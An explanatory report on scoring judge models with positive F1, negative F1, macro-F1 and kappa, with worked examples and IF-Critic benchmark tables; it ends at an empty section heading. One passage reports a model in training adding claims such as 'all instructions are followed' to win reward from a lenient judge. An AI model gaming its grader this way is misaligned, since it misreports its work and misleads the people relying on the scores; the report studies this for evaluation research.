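# Positive and negative F1 for judge models: scoring how well automated judges recognise passes and failures

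## What does a judge model decide, and how are its verdicts checked?

A judge model is a language model that decides whether a response, usually from another language model, meets a stated requirement. The requirement can be anything a person might ask for, such as a 200-word limit, a polite tone or no mention of price. Positive F1 and negative F1 score the judge by comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts. Positive F1 measures how well the judge recognises responses that meet the requirement, and negative F1 measures how well it recognises those that do not.

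Developers also use the terms grader, verifier and critic. In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes a model grader as a separate model that grades the output of the model being trained.

Laboratories use judge models where a simple program cannot do the checking. A script can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, run code against tests, or count words. IFEval, a widely cited test of how well models follow instructions, consists of 25 kinds of constraint that a script can check. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) points out that nonsense can pass such checks as long as it avoids commas and the forbidden letter. A script cannot judge whether a tone is friendly or whether a plan suits the person who asked for it. People can, but they are slow and expensive, and a benchmark has to be run again for every new model.

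Training needs far more verdicts than benchmarks do. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a prompt, each response receives a number called a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of response more likely. Each step may require verdicts on many long responses against several requirements, which makes even machine judging costly, as Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Laboratories use machine judges anyway. For tasks that are hard to check, the older method was a reward model that learned from many human ratings to output a single number. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek abandoned this method for its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the model being trained now also grades responses against written criteria. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using rule-based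 checkers for logic, code and instruction following, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and a judge with written criteria for research reports.

A judge's errors carry over into the benchmark scores and model training that rely on its verdicts. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same responses from one model. The model's benchmark score was 80% with GPT-4o as the judge and 55% with GPT-5.1. Asking the judges to reason in writing about one requirement at a time narrowed the range to 62–74%, still wide enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard. A model trained on a judge's verdicts can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a model in training add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge rewarded them.

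### From an instruction to a checklist

Most real instructions ask for several things at once, and a single verdict on the whole response would hide which of them went wrong. The usual remedy is to split the instruction into constraints. A constraint is one requirement that a judge can check by itself, and the full list for an instruction is its checklist. (Many papers call the checklist a rubric and its entries criteria.) He and colleagues give an example from a conversation about hiking in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States. A human expert wrote the checklist and then checked one model's response against it:

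| Constraint | Verdict | What the expert found |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend 5 to 8 hikes in the Ozarks | Pass | Eight hikes |
| Put each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header | Fail | Bold only |
| Follow each header with 1 to 3 short paragraphs | Pass | Two per hike |
| Order the hikes from shortest to longest time | Pass | Correct order |
| End each section with the time the hike takes | Pass | Present for every hike |
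| Write the time in hours and minutes, in a set format | Pass | Format correct throughout |
| Replace two trails from the previous reply | Pass | Both replaced |

A judge model receives an instruction *x*, a response *y* and a constraint *c*, and returns a verdict *j* of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Some judges use a finer scale (the judge of research reports in *Step 3.5 Flash* can also return "partially satisfied"), but the two-way verdict is the most common, and the F1 scores discussed here assume it.

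The verdicts then have to become one number. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, take the share of constraints that pass:

*r* = (*j*₁ + *j*₂ + … + *j*ₙ) / *n*

For the hiking response this gives 6/7, or about 0.86. He and colleagues use a stricter rule in both their benchmark and their preferred training reward. A response earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, so the hiking response earns 0. A single lenient verdict that overlooked the missing italics and underlining would raise its reward to 1, the same as for a flawless response.

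### Gold labels

To measure how often a judge errs, researchers need the correct verdict for each case, called the gold label. The expert's verdicts on the hiking response are gold labels. He and colleagues trained a judge on thousands of such annotated responses and tested it on a held-out portion.

Producing gold labels takes care because people disagree about questions such as whether a tone is friendly enough. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues recruited 22 college students and had two of them judge each response independently, while a third person did spot checks and settled disagreements. They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so that 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 after the first round and 0.87 in a later cross-check. Some constraints, such as word limits, need no annotators because a short program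 can label them more reliably than a person.

Some gold labels come from models instead of people or programs. Pan and colleagues used a panel in which four judge models voted and two stronger reasoning models reviewed the cases on which the four stayed divided. They discarded cases on which the reviewers also disagreed. Human annotators labelled 160 of the remaining cases and agreed with the panel on 85%. A judge that matched those humans perfectly would therefore score about 85% against the panel's labels, and small differences between judges near that level mean little.

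Xie and colleagues took all their labels from a single model, GPT-4o. They treat these labels as a practical target, not as human truth. A manual audit of 600 verdicts found 90.9% agreement, with most disputes over subjective qualities such as completeness and clarity. Even so, a high score on their test mainly shows that a judge agrees with GPT-4o. On the hard portion of *RubricEval*, GPT-4o did little better than chance. Other judges had disagreed on those cases, so the result does not show that GPT-4o's everyday verdicts are unreliable, but it is a reason to check where the labels came from before trusting a score.

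The comparison with gold labels also does not cover the judge's reasons. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) checked machine-written verdicts on 353 constraints by hand while building training data for a judge. They found that 96% of the verdicts were correct but only 92% of the explanations were, so some correct verdicts rested on faulty reasoning. Such verdicts count as successes in every score described below.

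### Four outcomes

With two possible verdicts and two possible gold labels, each case ends in one of four ways. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, on 75 cases that really pass and 25 that really fail (the numbers are invented):

| | Gold label: pass | Gold label: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge says pass** | 70 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) | 80 |
| **Judge says failure** | 5 false negatives (FN) | 15 true negatives (TN) | 20 |
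| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

In terms such as "false positive", the second word is the judge's verdict, positive for a pass and negative for a failure. The first word shows whether the gold label agrees with that verdict. A false positive, or false acceptance, is a flawed response that the judge passed, and a false negative, or false rejection, is a sound response that it marked as a failure.

The base rate is the share of real passes in the set, here 75%. It does not depend on the judge.

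Precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of a given kind that are correct. Of the 80 cases the judge passed, 70 were real passes, so its precision on passes is 70/80, or 87.5%. Recall is the share of cases with a given gold label that the judge identified correctly. The judge passed 70 of the 75 real passes, so its recall on passes is 70/75, or 93.3%. Recall on passes is also called the true positive rate (TPR).

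Precision and recall can also be calculated for failures. The judge rejected 20 cases and was right about 15, so its precision on failures is 75%. It caught 15 of the 25 actual failures, so its recall on failures, also called the true negative rate (TNR), is 60%. If these verdicts served as training rewards, 40% of flawed responses would receive the reward meant for sound ones. An F1 score combines precision and recall for one class, so a judge has two F1 scores, one for passes and one for failures.

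### Which class is positive

This report treats a pass as positive and a failure as negative, though the arithmetic would also work with the classes swapped. Safety researchers often swap them because they are looking for violations, much as a medical test is "positive" when it finds the disease. Under their convention, a true positive is a harmful response that the judge caught.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) tested a safety judge on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The judge caught 63 violations and missed 20. It cleared 784 of the 917 safe responses and wrongly flagged the other 133. With violations as the positive class, recall is 76% and precision is 32%. If safe responses are the positive class instead, the same verdicts give a recall of 85% and a precision of 98%.

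The two recalls swap, since the true positive rate under one convention is the true negative rate under the other. Precision has no such counterpart in the usual pair of precision and recall, so the 98% has to be calculated from the counts. The F1 scores swap as well. This judge's F1 is about 0.45 on violations and 0.91 on safe responses, so a safety paper's "positive F1" of 0.45 is a negative F1 of 0.45 when a pass is positive. Anyone who compares judges across papers first has to check which class each paper treats as positive.

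### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A judge can be graded by its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the gold labels, but accuracy can be fairly high even if the judge never catches a failure. The invented judge's accuracy is (70 + 15)/100, or 85%. A program that printed "pass" every time, without looking at the response, would reach 75%, because it would be right on all 75 real passes and wrong on all 25 failures.

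Accuracy can rank that program above a judge that finds most of the failures. A strict judge might reject 20 of the 25 failures and accept 54 of the 75 passes, wrongly rejecting the other 21. Its accuracy would be 74%, one point below the program's. The same problem appears in the data of Collot and colleagues, whose two safety judges reached accuracies of 85% and 90%, while answering "safe" every time would have scored 91.7%.

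The trouble lies in how accuracy weights the two kinds of case:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR

When most cases are passes, accuracy depends almost entirely on the true positive rate. The invented judge has a true positive rate of 93.3% and a true negative rate of 60%. Its accuracy rises from 76.7% on a set with equal numbers of passes and failures to 90% on a set with 90% passes, only because the second set has a smaller share of failures, which the judge recognises less reliably.

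Such imbalance is normal in tests of instruction following, because even a mediocre response meets most of the constraints on its list, as the hiking response did. Responses meet 74.6% of the constraints in *IF-RewardBench* and from 71% to 82% in the four test sets of *IF-CRITIC*.

The imbalance between passes and failures should grow as models improve. The benchmark of Mehta and colleagues has about 21 constraints per prompt, and in June 2026 the best model on its leaderboard met all of them on 40.4% of the tasks. If each constraint failed independently, the model would meet about 96% of individual constraints. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, so the true share may be somewhat lower, but a judge that approved everything would still have high accuracy on that model's responses. For this reason, Pan and colleagues left plain accuracy out of their main results and reported measures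 that weight passes and failures equally, including the average of the two F1 scores.

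## How are positive F1, negative F1 and their average calculated?

An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class. The harmonic mean of two numbers *P* and *R* is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The invented judge with 100 verdicts has a precision of 0.875 and a recall of 0.933 on passes, so

positive F1 = 2 × 0.875 × 0.933 / (0.875 + 0.933) = 0.903

On failures its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60, so

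negative F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.667

The average F1 is the ordinary mean of the two scores, here 0.785. Many papers call it macro-F1, where "macro" means each class counts equally, however many cases it has.

The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of its two components than an ordinary mean does. Suppose a judge rejects only one of the 100 responses, and that response is a real failure. Its precision on failures is 100%, but its recall is 4%, because it missed the other 24. The ordinary mean of the two is 0.52, which is misleadingly high for a judge that missed almost every failure, while the harmonic mean is 0.077. A judge that rejects all 100 responses has a recall of 100% on failures and a precision of 25%. The ordinary mean is 0.625, while the F1 is 0.40.

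F1 can also be written as 2*R* × *P* / (*P* + *R*). Since *P* / (*P* + *R*) is never more than 1, F1 is never more than twice the recall or, by the same argument, twice the precision. A judge that catches 4% of failures therefore cannot have a negative F1 above 0.08, even if all its rejections are correct.

### The same scores from counts

Most evaluation code skips precision and recall and works from the four counts. Precision on passes is TP / (TP + FP) and recall is TP / (TP + FN). A harmonic mean equals 2 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, and the reciprocals add up neatly:

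1/*P* + 1/*R* = (TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP = (2TP + FP + FN)/TP

Dividing 2 by this sum gives the count form. For failures, precision is TN / (TN + FN) and recall is TN / (TN + FP), and the same steps lead to a matching formula:

positive F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

negative F1 = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

| | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | TP = 70 | TN = 15 |
| Errors (FP + FN) | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
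| F1 from counts | 140/155 | 30/45 |
| F1 | 0.903 | 0.667 |

Each denominator counts how often a label appears in the gold labels and the judge's verdicts combined. There are 75 gold passes and 80 pass verdicts, for a total of 155. Of these, 140 have a matching "pass" from the other source, so positive F1 is the chance that a "pass" picked at random from these 155 has a match. For failures, there are 25 gold labels and 20 verdicts, and 30 of those 45 match.

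### Both scores contain the same errors

Every error counts in both scores. When the judge passes a flawed response, for example, it makes a wrong pass verdict and also misses a failure. Both scores therefore have the form 2*x* / (2*x* + FP + FN), where *x* is TP for positive F1 and TN for negative F1. If the judge makes at least one error, the score rises with *x*, so negative F1 is lower than positive F1 exactly when TN is smaller than TP.

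A gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence about skill. A judge that recognises 90% of passes and 90% of failures would have a positive F1 of 0.93 and a negative F1 of 0.82 on a test where 74.6% of the items are passes, the base rate of *IF-RewardBench*. At that base rate, any judge that accepts more than 34% of the real passes will have a lower negative F1 than positive F1, because its true positives outnumber all the failures in the set. The human checkers whom Wen and colleagues recruited as a baseline for *IF-RewardBench* also show the gap, scoring 0.923 on passes and 0.744 on failures. The useful comparison is between judges on the same test, or between a judge and those humans.

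As Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out, average F1 does not depend on how the errors divide into false positives and false negatives. This is true only while TP and TN stay fixed. On a given set of cases they cannot stay fixed, because each false acceptance removes one true negative and each false rejection removes one true positive. Suppose the invented judge still made 15 errors on its 75 passes and 25 failures, but all of one kind:

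| | TP | TN | Accuracy | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 false acceptances | 75 | 10 | 85% | 0.909 | 0.571 | 0.740 |
| 15 false rejections | 60 | 25 | 85% | 0.889 | 0.769 | 0.829 |

Positive F1 hardly changes, since 15 verdicts are a small part of 75 passes, but negative F1 changes by 0.20. When failures are the smaller class, most of the difference between judges in average F1 comes from negative F1.

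### Pooling verdicts or averaging over examples

A benchmark contains many instructions, each with its own constraints and responses, and there are two ways to arrive at one F1 for the whole set. An evaluator can put every verdict into a single table and calculate F1 once (pooling), or calculate F1 for each example and take the mean. The results can differ a great deal. In this invented case the judge makes no false rejections:

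| | Real failures | Caught | Missed | Negative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Example B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Pooled | 11 | 3 | 8 | 0.43 |
| Mean of A and B | | | | 0.67 |

The pooled score can also be higher than the mean. If the judge missed the only failure in A and caught nine of the ten in B, the pooled score would be 0.90 and the mean 0.47.

The pooled score is a weighted mean of the examples' scores, where each example's weight is its number of real failures plus the number of times the judge rejected something in it. Example A has a weight of 2 and example B a weight of 12. Pooling therefore gives more weight to examples with long checklists and many flawed responses, while the plain mean gives an example with one failure the same weight as an example with ten. The plain mean is also noisier, because a single missed failure can take an example's negative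 F1 from 1 to 0.

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues write that they compute both F1 scores "in each example". This suggests that they average over examples, although the phrase does not specify how they combine the results. Each example is one instruction with its checklist and several responses. On average it has 5.4 constraints and 7.1 responses, which gives roughly 38 verdicts, about ten of them on real failures. They kept a response only if it could be ranked against another, which requires that one of the two meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Every example therefore contains at least one pass and one failure, which avoids the common problem of small tables that have none of one or the other.

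When a benchmark has several parts, the overall score also depends on how they are weighted. *IF-RewardBench* has 393 single-turn instructions, 202 from longer conversations and 247 with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the developer. Its overall scores are plain means of the three parts' scores, so an instruction from a longer conversation counts almost twice as much as a single-turn one. Weighting the parts by their number of instructions would change the human baseline's negative F1 only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.752. The difference could be larger in a benchmark whose parts vary more in size or difficulty.

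### Two formulas called macro-F1

Macro-F1 can mean either of two calculations. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". Averaged F1 is the mean of positive and negative F1, as above. To get F1 of averages, you average the two precisions, average the two recalls, and take the harmonic mean of the results.

For the invented judge, mean precision is (0.875 + 0.75)/2 = 0.8125 and mean recall is (0.933 + 0.60)/2 = 0.767. Their harmonic mean, the F1 of averages, is 0.789, while averaged F1 is 0.785. A difference of 0.004 would rarely matter, but Opitz and Burst proved that the gap can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 with two classes and that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1. If the judge gets some cases of each class right, the two formulas agree only when it makes equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections.

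One of their numerical examples can be read as a judge that approves nearly everything. It accepts all 100 real passes and 10,000 of the 10,100 real failures, and rejects the other 100. Positive and negative F1 are both 0.02, so averaged F1 is also 0.02. But the judge has perfect recall on passes and perfect precision on failures, while its recall on failures and precision on passes are both about 0.01. Mean precision and mean recall are therefore both 0.505, and so is F1 of averages.

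The choice of formula can also change which classifier scores higher. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, a shift towards one class raised F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They also generated 1,000 random data sets in which 95% of cases belonged to one class, and had a program guess at random. F1 of averages reached 0.56, while averaged F1 reached no more than about 0.41, and the two rankings of the results matched only loosely (a rank correlation of 0.69). Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers at least to state which formula they use. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021), for example, still defines macro-F1 as F1 of averages.

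Two further variants have similar names. Weighted F1 multiplies each class's score by its share of the cases, which for the invented judge gives 0.75 × 0.903 + 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.844. This brings back the dominance of the larger class that the plain average removes. Opitz also shows that weighted F1 can fall when a classifier gets an additional case right. Micro-F1 adds up the counts for both classes before applying the formula. Each error then appears twice, once as a wrong verdict of one kind and once as a missed case of the other, and the result is plain accuracy:

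2(TP + TN) / (2(TP + TN) + 2(FP + FN)) = (TP + TN) / all verdicts

### Empty classes and unreadable verdicts

Negative F1 doesn't work well when a set contains no failures. If the judge wrongly rejects any responses, negative F1 is 0, whether it rejects one or fifty. If the judge rejects none, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Opitz and Burst set such scores to 0, so a judge that correctly passes every response has a positive F1 of 1, a negative F1 of 0 and an average of 0.5. Other options are to count the undefined score as 1 or to leave the example out. The choice matters most for per-example averages on responses from strong models, where many examples may contain no failures.

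A real case is *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, recognise faulty steps. One of its nine categories consists of 165 solutions with no faulty steps. The overall metric combines positive and negative F1, yet models that made mistakes in this category score as high as 99.8 out of 100. These models must have rejected some correct steps, so their negative F1 is 0 and an equal average could not exceed 50. The category's scores must therefore be calculated differently, and they raise each model's result for the group of categories that includes this one.

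Unreadable verdicts also force a choice. A judge model writes text, and sometimes the evaluation program cannot find a clear pass or fail in it. Suppose this happens on five of the 15 failures that the invented judge would otherwise have caught. The rule for such cases changes the negative F1:

| Rule for the five unreadable verdicts | TN | FP + FN | Negative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as "failure" | 15 | 15 | 0.67 |
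| Leave them out | 10 | 15 | 0.57 |
| Count them as "pass" | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

Counting an unreadable verdict as "failure" credits the judge with a correct answer it never gave when the response is flawed, and adds a false rejection when the response is sound. Leaving these cases out is fair only if they are no harder than the rest, and a judge may well produce unreadable verdicts more often on the longest and most difficult responses. The safest rule is to count every unreadable verdict as an error, whatever the gold label, and to report how many there were.

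### Related scores in tests of reasoning steps

Song and colleagues call their overall metric the PRMScore:

PRMScore = *w*₁ × negative F1 + *w*₂ × positive F1

The weights were chosen to separate the models under test as widely as possible. *MPBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about images and text, uses the same weighted sum of positive and negative F1 but sets both weights to 0.5, so its score equals average F1, although it has a different name.

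Both benchmarks cite the earlier *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) as their model, but its "F1" is a different quantity. *ProcessBench* contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to maths problems, 2,221 with an error and 1,179 without. The judge has to name the earliest faulty step or state that every step is correct. *ProcessBench* calculates accuracy separately for the faulty and the correct solutions, and its F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, without using precision.

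Scored this way, the invented judge's two accuracies would be its true positive rate, 0.933, and its true negative rate, 0.60. Their harmonic mean is 0.73, compared with an average F1 of 0.785. The 0.73 is slightly generous, because *ProcessBench* gives no credit to a judge that notices an error but names the wrong step. An advantage of the *ProcessBench* score is that it does not change with the base rate, since each accuracy uses cases from only one class. It also drops to 0 if a judge never finds an error. Because the two measures are calculated differently, a judge with a *ProcessBench* score of 0.73 is not necessarily as good as one with an average F1 of 0.73.

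### Origins in search and medicine

F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. In the 1970s the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed a measure of search quality that combines precision and recall, with an adjustable weight between them. In today's notation it is

F*β* = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

A *β* above 1 gives recall more weight, and *β* = 1 gives the F1 score. In search, the class of interest is the relevant documents, and true negatives are the irrelevant documents that the search engine leaves out. F1 excludes true negatives because they may be nearly the whole collection, and counting them would give even a poor search a high score. When a judge checks responses, however, true negatives are the flawed responses it caught, so reporting only positive F1 omits the count that matters most for finding errors.

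Medical statisticians arrived at the same formulas while studying how well two raters agree. The raters might be two physicians who examine the same patients or, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) mention in *Beyond kappa*, two competing diagnostic devices. Neither rater is assumed to be correct. In 1990 Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for positive and negative findings. Positive agreement is twice the number of patients whom both raters call positive, divided by the total number of positive ratings from the two. If one rater is the judge and the other is the annotator who supplies the gold labels, positive agreement is positive F1 and negative agreement is negative F1. Because the formulas treat both raters alike, switching the judge and the annotator would swap precision and recall but leave both F1 scores unchanged.

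Eugene Rogot and Irving Goldberg proposed the average of positive and negative F1 in 1966 as an index of agreement between two ratings of the same people. The use of the two scores as a pair came later.

### Correcting for chance gives Cohen's kappa

Even a judge that guesses will agree with some of the gold labels. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Wen and colleagues used to check their annotators, removes this part of the agreement:

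kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gwet (2008) calculates the chance agreement in kappa by multiplying the two raters' shares of ratings in each category and adding the products. In the invented set, 75% of the gold labels are passes and the judge passed 80% of cases, so chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65. The observed agreement is the judge's accuracy, 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.20/0.35, or 0.571.

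The same correction can be applied to an F1 score, and the result, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss discussed in 1975, is again kappa. Let *p* be the share of passes in the gold labels, *q* the share of cases the judge passes, and *a* the share of true positives. Then positive F1 is 2*a* / (*p* + *q*). A judge that passed the same share of cases at random would have *pq* in place of *a*, so its expected positive F1 is 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*). Subtracting this from the observed score and dividing by the greatest possible improvement gives

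corrected positive F1 = 2(*a* − *pq*) / (*p* + *q* − 2*pq*)

For kappa, the observed agreement is 1 − *p* − *q* + 2*a* and the chance agreement is 1 − *p* − *q* + 2*pq*. Their difference is 2(*a* − *pq*), and 1 minus the chance agreement is *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. Kappa is the first divided by the second, so the two fractions are identical.

Negative F1 gives the same result, because kappa does not change when passes and failures swap names. The step to the average is then short. Each F1 score exceeds its chance value by kappa × (1 − chance value). Taking the mean of these two equations shows that average F1 exceeds its own chance value by the same rule, so its corrected value is also kappa. The invented judge's numbers agree:

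| | Observed | Expected by chance | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.571 |
| Positive F1 | 0.903 | 0.774 | 0.571 |
| Negative F1 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.571 |
| Average F1 | 0.785 | 0.498 | 0.571 |

The judge's F1 of 0.67 on failures is thus as far above chance as its 0.90 on passes, relative to the room for improvement. A judge that guesses can expect an average F1 of at most about 0.5, which also makes an average of 0.785 look less impressive. According to Opitz, a guessing judge reaches 0.5 only if it passes the same share of cases as the gold labels do.

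Average F1 and kappa can still rank judges differently, because the chance value depends on how many cases a judge passes. If one judge rejects only two of the 100 cases, both real failures, its average F1 is 0.51 and its kappa is 0.12. A second judge that rejects 25 cases, only eight of them real failures, has a higher average F1 (0.55) but a lower kappa (0.09). Converting one measure into the other also requires a single pooled table, so a mean of F1 scores over many examples cannot be converted into the kappa of the whole set.

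## Why does averaging the two scores expose a judge that rarely rejects?

A judge that rarely rejects catches few failures, so its negative F1 is close to 0 and its average F1 cannot rise much above 0.5. When most responses pass, even a judge that approves everything can have high positive F1 and accuracy.

### The score for approving everything

Take a judge that passes every case in a set with base rate *p*. As shares of the set, its true positives are *p* and its false positives are 1 − *p*, and it has no false negatives or true negatives. The count formulas then give

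positive F1 = 2*p* / (2*p* + 1 − *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

negative F1 = 0

average F1 = *p* / (1 + *p*)

At a base rate of 75%, this judge has a positive F1 of 0.857 and an average of 0.429. At 96%, roughly the share of constraints that the strongest model met on Mehta and colleagues' benchmark, its positive F1 rises to 0.98, but its average rises only to 0.49.

A judge that cannot tell good responses from bad ones maximises its expected positive F1 by approving everything. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this for classifiers in general. Suppose such a judge passes *c* cases from a set with *a* real passes, which make up a proportion *p* of the set. On average, *cp* of its verdicts will be true positives, so its expected positive F1 is 2*cp* / (*a* + *c*), which grows with every extra case it passes. *The Dutch Draw* (2022)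 reaches the same result for the whole F*β* family by calculating the best expected score of a classifier that ignores its input. A positive F1 therefore means little until it is compared with 2*p* / (1 + *p*), the score for approving everything.

Negative F1 alone has the opposite weakness, because a judge that rejects everything scores 2(1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*) on failures despite scoring 0 on passes. Averaging the two scores penalises both a judge that passes everything and one that rejects everything. Either would get a higher average by guessing at random in proportion to the base rate.

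### The IF-Critic evaluation

In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen and colleagues report both F1 scores for nine judges on four test sets. Each case is one constraint checked against one response. The last two columns show what a judge would score by approving everything, with a negative F1 of 0 in each set:

| Test set | Instructions | Cases | Failures | Base rate | Positive F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
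| EvalCritic | 150 | 1,411 | 406 | 71.2% | 0.832 | 0.416 |
| CFBench | 150 | 1,070 | 252 | 76.4% | 0.867 | 0.433 |
| TRACE | 150 | 1,634 | 297 | 81.8% | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| Multi-IF | 454 | 1,220 | 320 | 73.8% | 0.849 | 0.425 |

EvalCritic comes from a collection that Wen and colleagues built for training models. They took requests from real use and had DeepSeek-R1 add constraints to them. One resulting instruction is to explain machine learning in five stages, with a cooking analogy in each and no formulas. The other three sets are samples from existing benchmarks. The full TRACE set, which *IOPO* (2024) introduced, has 1,042 instructions with an average of 4.89 constraints and a maximum of 15. Wen and colleagues used only the first round of the Chinese version of Multi-IF, a benchmark of conversations in several languages.

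For each instruction, two of six models with varying abilities each wrote a response. On the first three sets, two annotators judged every constraint independently, a third person cross-checked their work, and they discussed disagreements until they agreed. The labels for Multi-IF came from the benchmark's own checking program.

The annotators had to mark a constraint as not followed if they found any omission or error. The judges had the same standard, with instructions to be "as strict as possible" and to pass a response only if it met every part of the constraint. Looser instructions therefore cannot explain why a judge in this evaluation was more lenient than the annotators.

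Eight of the judges are general-purpose models released in 2024 and 2025, from Google's Gemini-3-Pro to open models such as Qwen-2.5-72B. The ninth is IF-Critic, a much smaller model (14 billion parameters) that Wen and colleagues trained for this task. The general-purpose models judged every set twice, once with the whole checklist in a single prompt and once with a separate prompt for each constraint. These are the results with the whole checklist, which is also how IF-Critic works. Each cell gives positive F1 and then negative F1, and the test sets run from the lowest base rate to the highest:

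| Judge | EvalCritic | Multi-IF | CFBench | TRACE | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Critic | 0.927 / 0.806 | 0.945 / 0.844 | 0.937 / 0.785 | 0.942 / 0.739 | 0.866 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.902 / 0.742 | 0.960 / 0.892 | 0.945 / 0.808 | 0.932 / 0.655 | 0.855 |
| o4-mini | 0.911 / 0.753 | 0.964 / 0.900 | 0.935 / 0.761 | 0.925 / 0.639 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.895 / 0.716 | 0.938 / 0.828 | 0.928 / 0.725 | 0.910 / 0.579 | 0.815 |
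| QwQ-32B | 0.892 / 0.663 | 0.933 / 0.793 | 0.922 / 0.716 | 0.922 / 0.570 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.883 / 0.560 | 0.933 / 0.799 | 0.918 / 0.637 | 0.923 / 0.517 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.862 / 0.391 | 0.916 / 0.718 | 0.905 / 0.585 | 0.915 / 0.400 | 0.712 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.855 / 0.347 | 0.909 / 0.664 | 0.897 / 0.512 | 0.909 / 0.325 | 0.677 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.849 / 0.278 | 0.889 / 0.548 | 0.894 / 0.424 | 0.914 / 0.330 | 0.641 |
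| *Approve everything* | 0.832 / 0 | 0.849 / 0 | 0.867 / 0 | 0.900 / 0 | 0.431 |

The models have similar positive F1 scores on EvalCritic, ranging from 0.849 to 0.927. Qwen-2.5-72B's 0.849 is only 0.017 higher than the score for approving every response. Negative F1 separates the models more clearly, with Qwen at 0.278 and IF-Critic at 0.806. A program that rejected every response would have a negative F1 of 0.447, higher than Qwen, GLM or Llama.

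On EvalCritic, the average of positive and negative F1 is 0.564 for Qwen and 0.867 for IF-Critic. Negative F1 accounts for 0.264 of the 0.303 gap, and positive F1 accounts for the other 0.039.

The differences at the top of the table are too small to settle which judge is best. Gemini-3-Pro's overall average is 0.857 when it judges one constraint at a time, 0.009 below IF-Critic's. When Wen and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with its default random sampling, instead of always taking the most likely next word as in the main results, its negative F1 on EvalCritic changed by 0.020. IF-Critic has the highest average on EvalCritic and TRACE, but Gemini-3-Pro is ahead on CFBench and o4-mini on Multi-IF. EvalCritic may also suit IF-Critic better than the other judges, because Wen and colleagues produced both its instructions and its checklists.

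Wen and colleagues also tested four models that pick the better of two responses. These models give no verdicts on single constraints, so they have no F1 scores here. In each test pair, one response met every constraint and the other did not. The four models chose the right response in 46% to 77% of pairs, depending on the model and the set, and IF-Critic did so in 88% to 98%. This comparison favours IF-Critic, because Wen and colleagues removed all pairs to which it gave equal scores, and each of those ties was a mistake.

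### Why positive F1 barely moves

The two scores respond differently when a judge starts to catch failures. The following figures are for an imaginary judge on EvalCritic that never rejects a sound response:

| Failures caught | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 406 | 0.832 | 0 | 0.416 |
| 68 of 406 (17%) | 0.856 | 0.287 | 0.571 |
| 203 of 406 (50%) | 0.908 | 0.667 | 0.787 |
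| 406 of 406 (100%) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going from approving everything to judging perfectly raises positive F1 by only 0.168, but it raises negative F1 from 0 to 1. When a judge rejects very little, catching another failure also adds the least to positive F1 and the most to negative F1. Lipton and colleagues note that F1 gives increasing returns on true negatives when the number of false negatives is fixed, so each additional failure caught raises positive F1 slightly more than the one before. Negative F1 rises by less with each catch.

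### Recovering the errors from published scores

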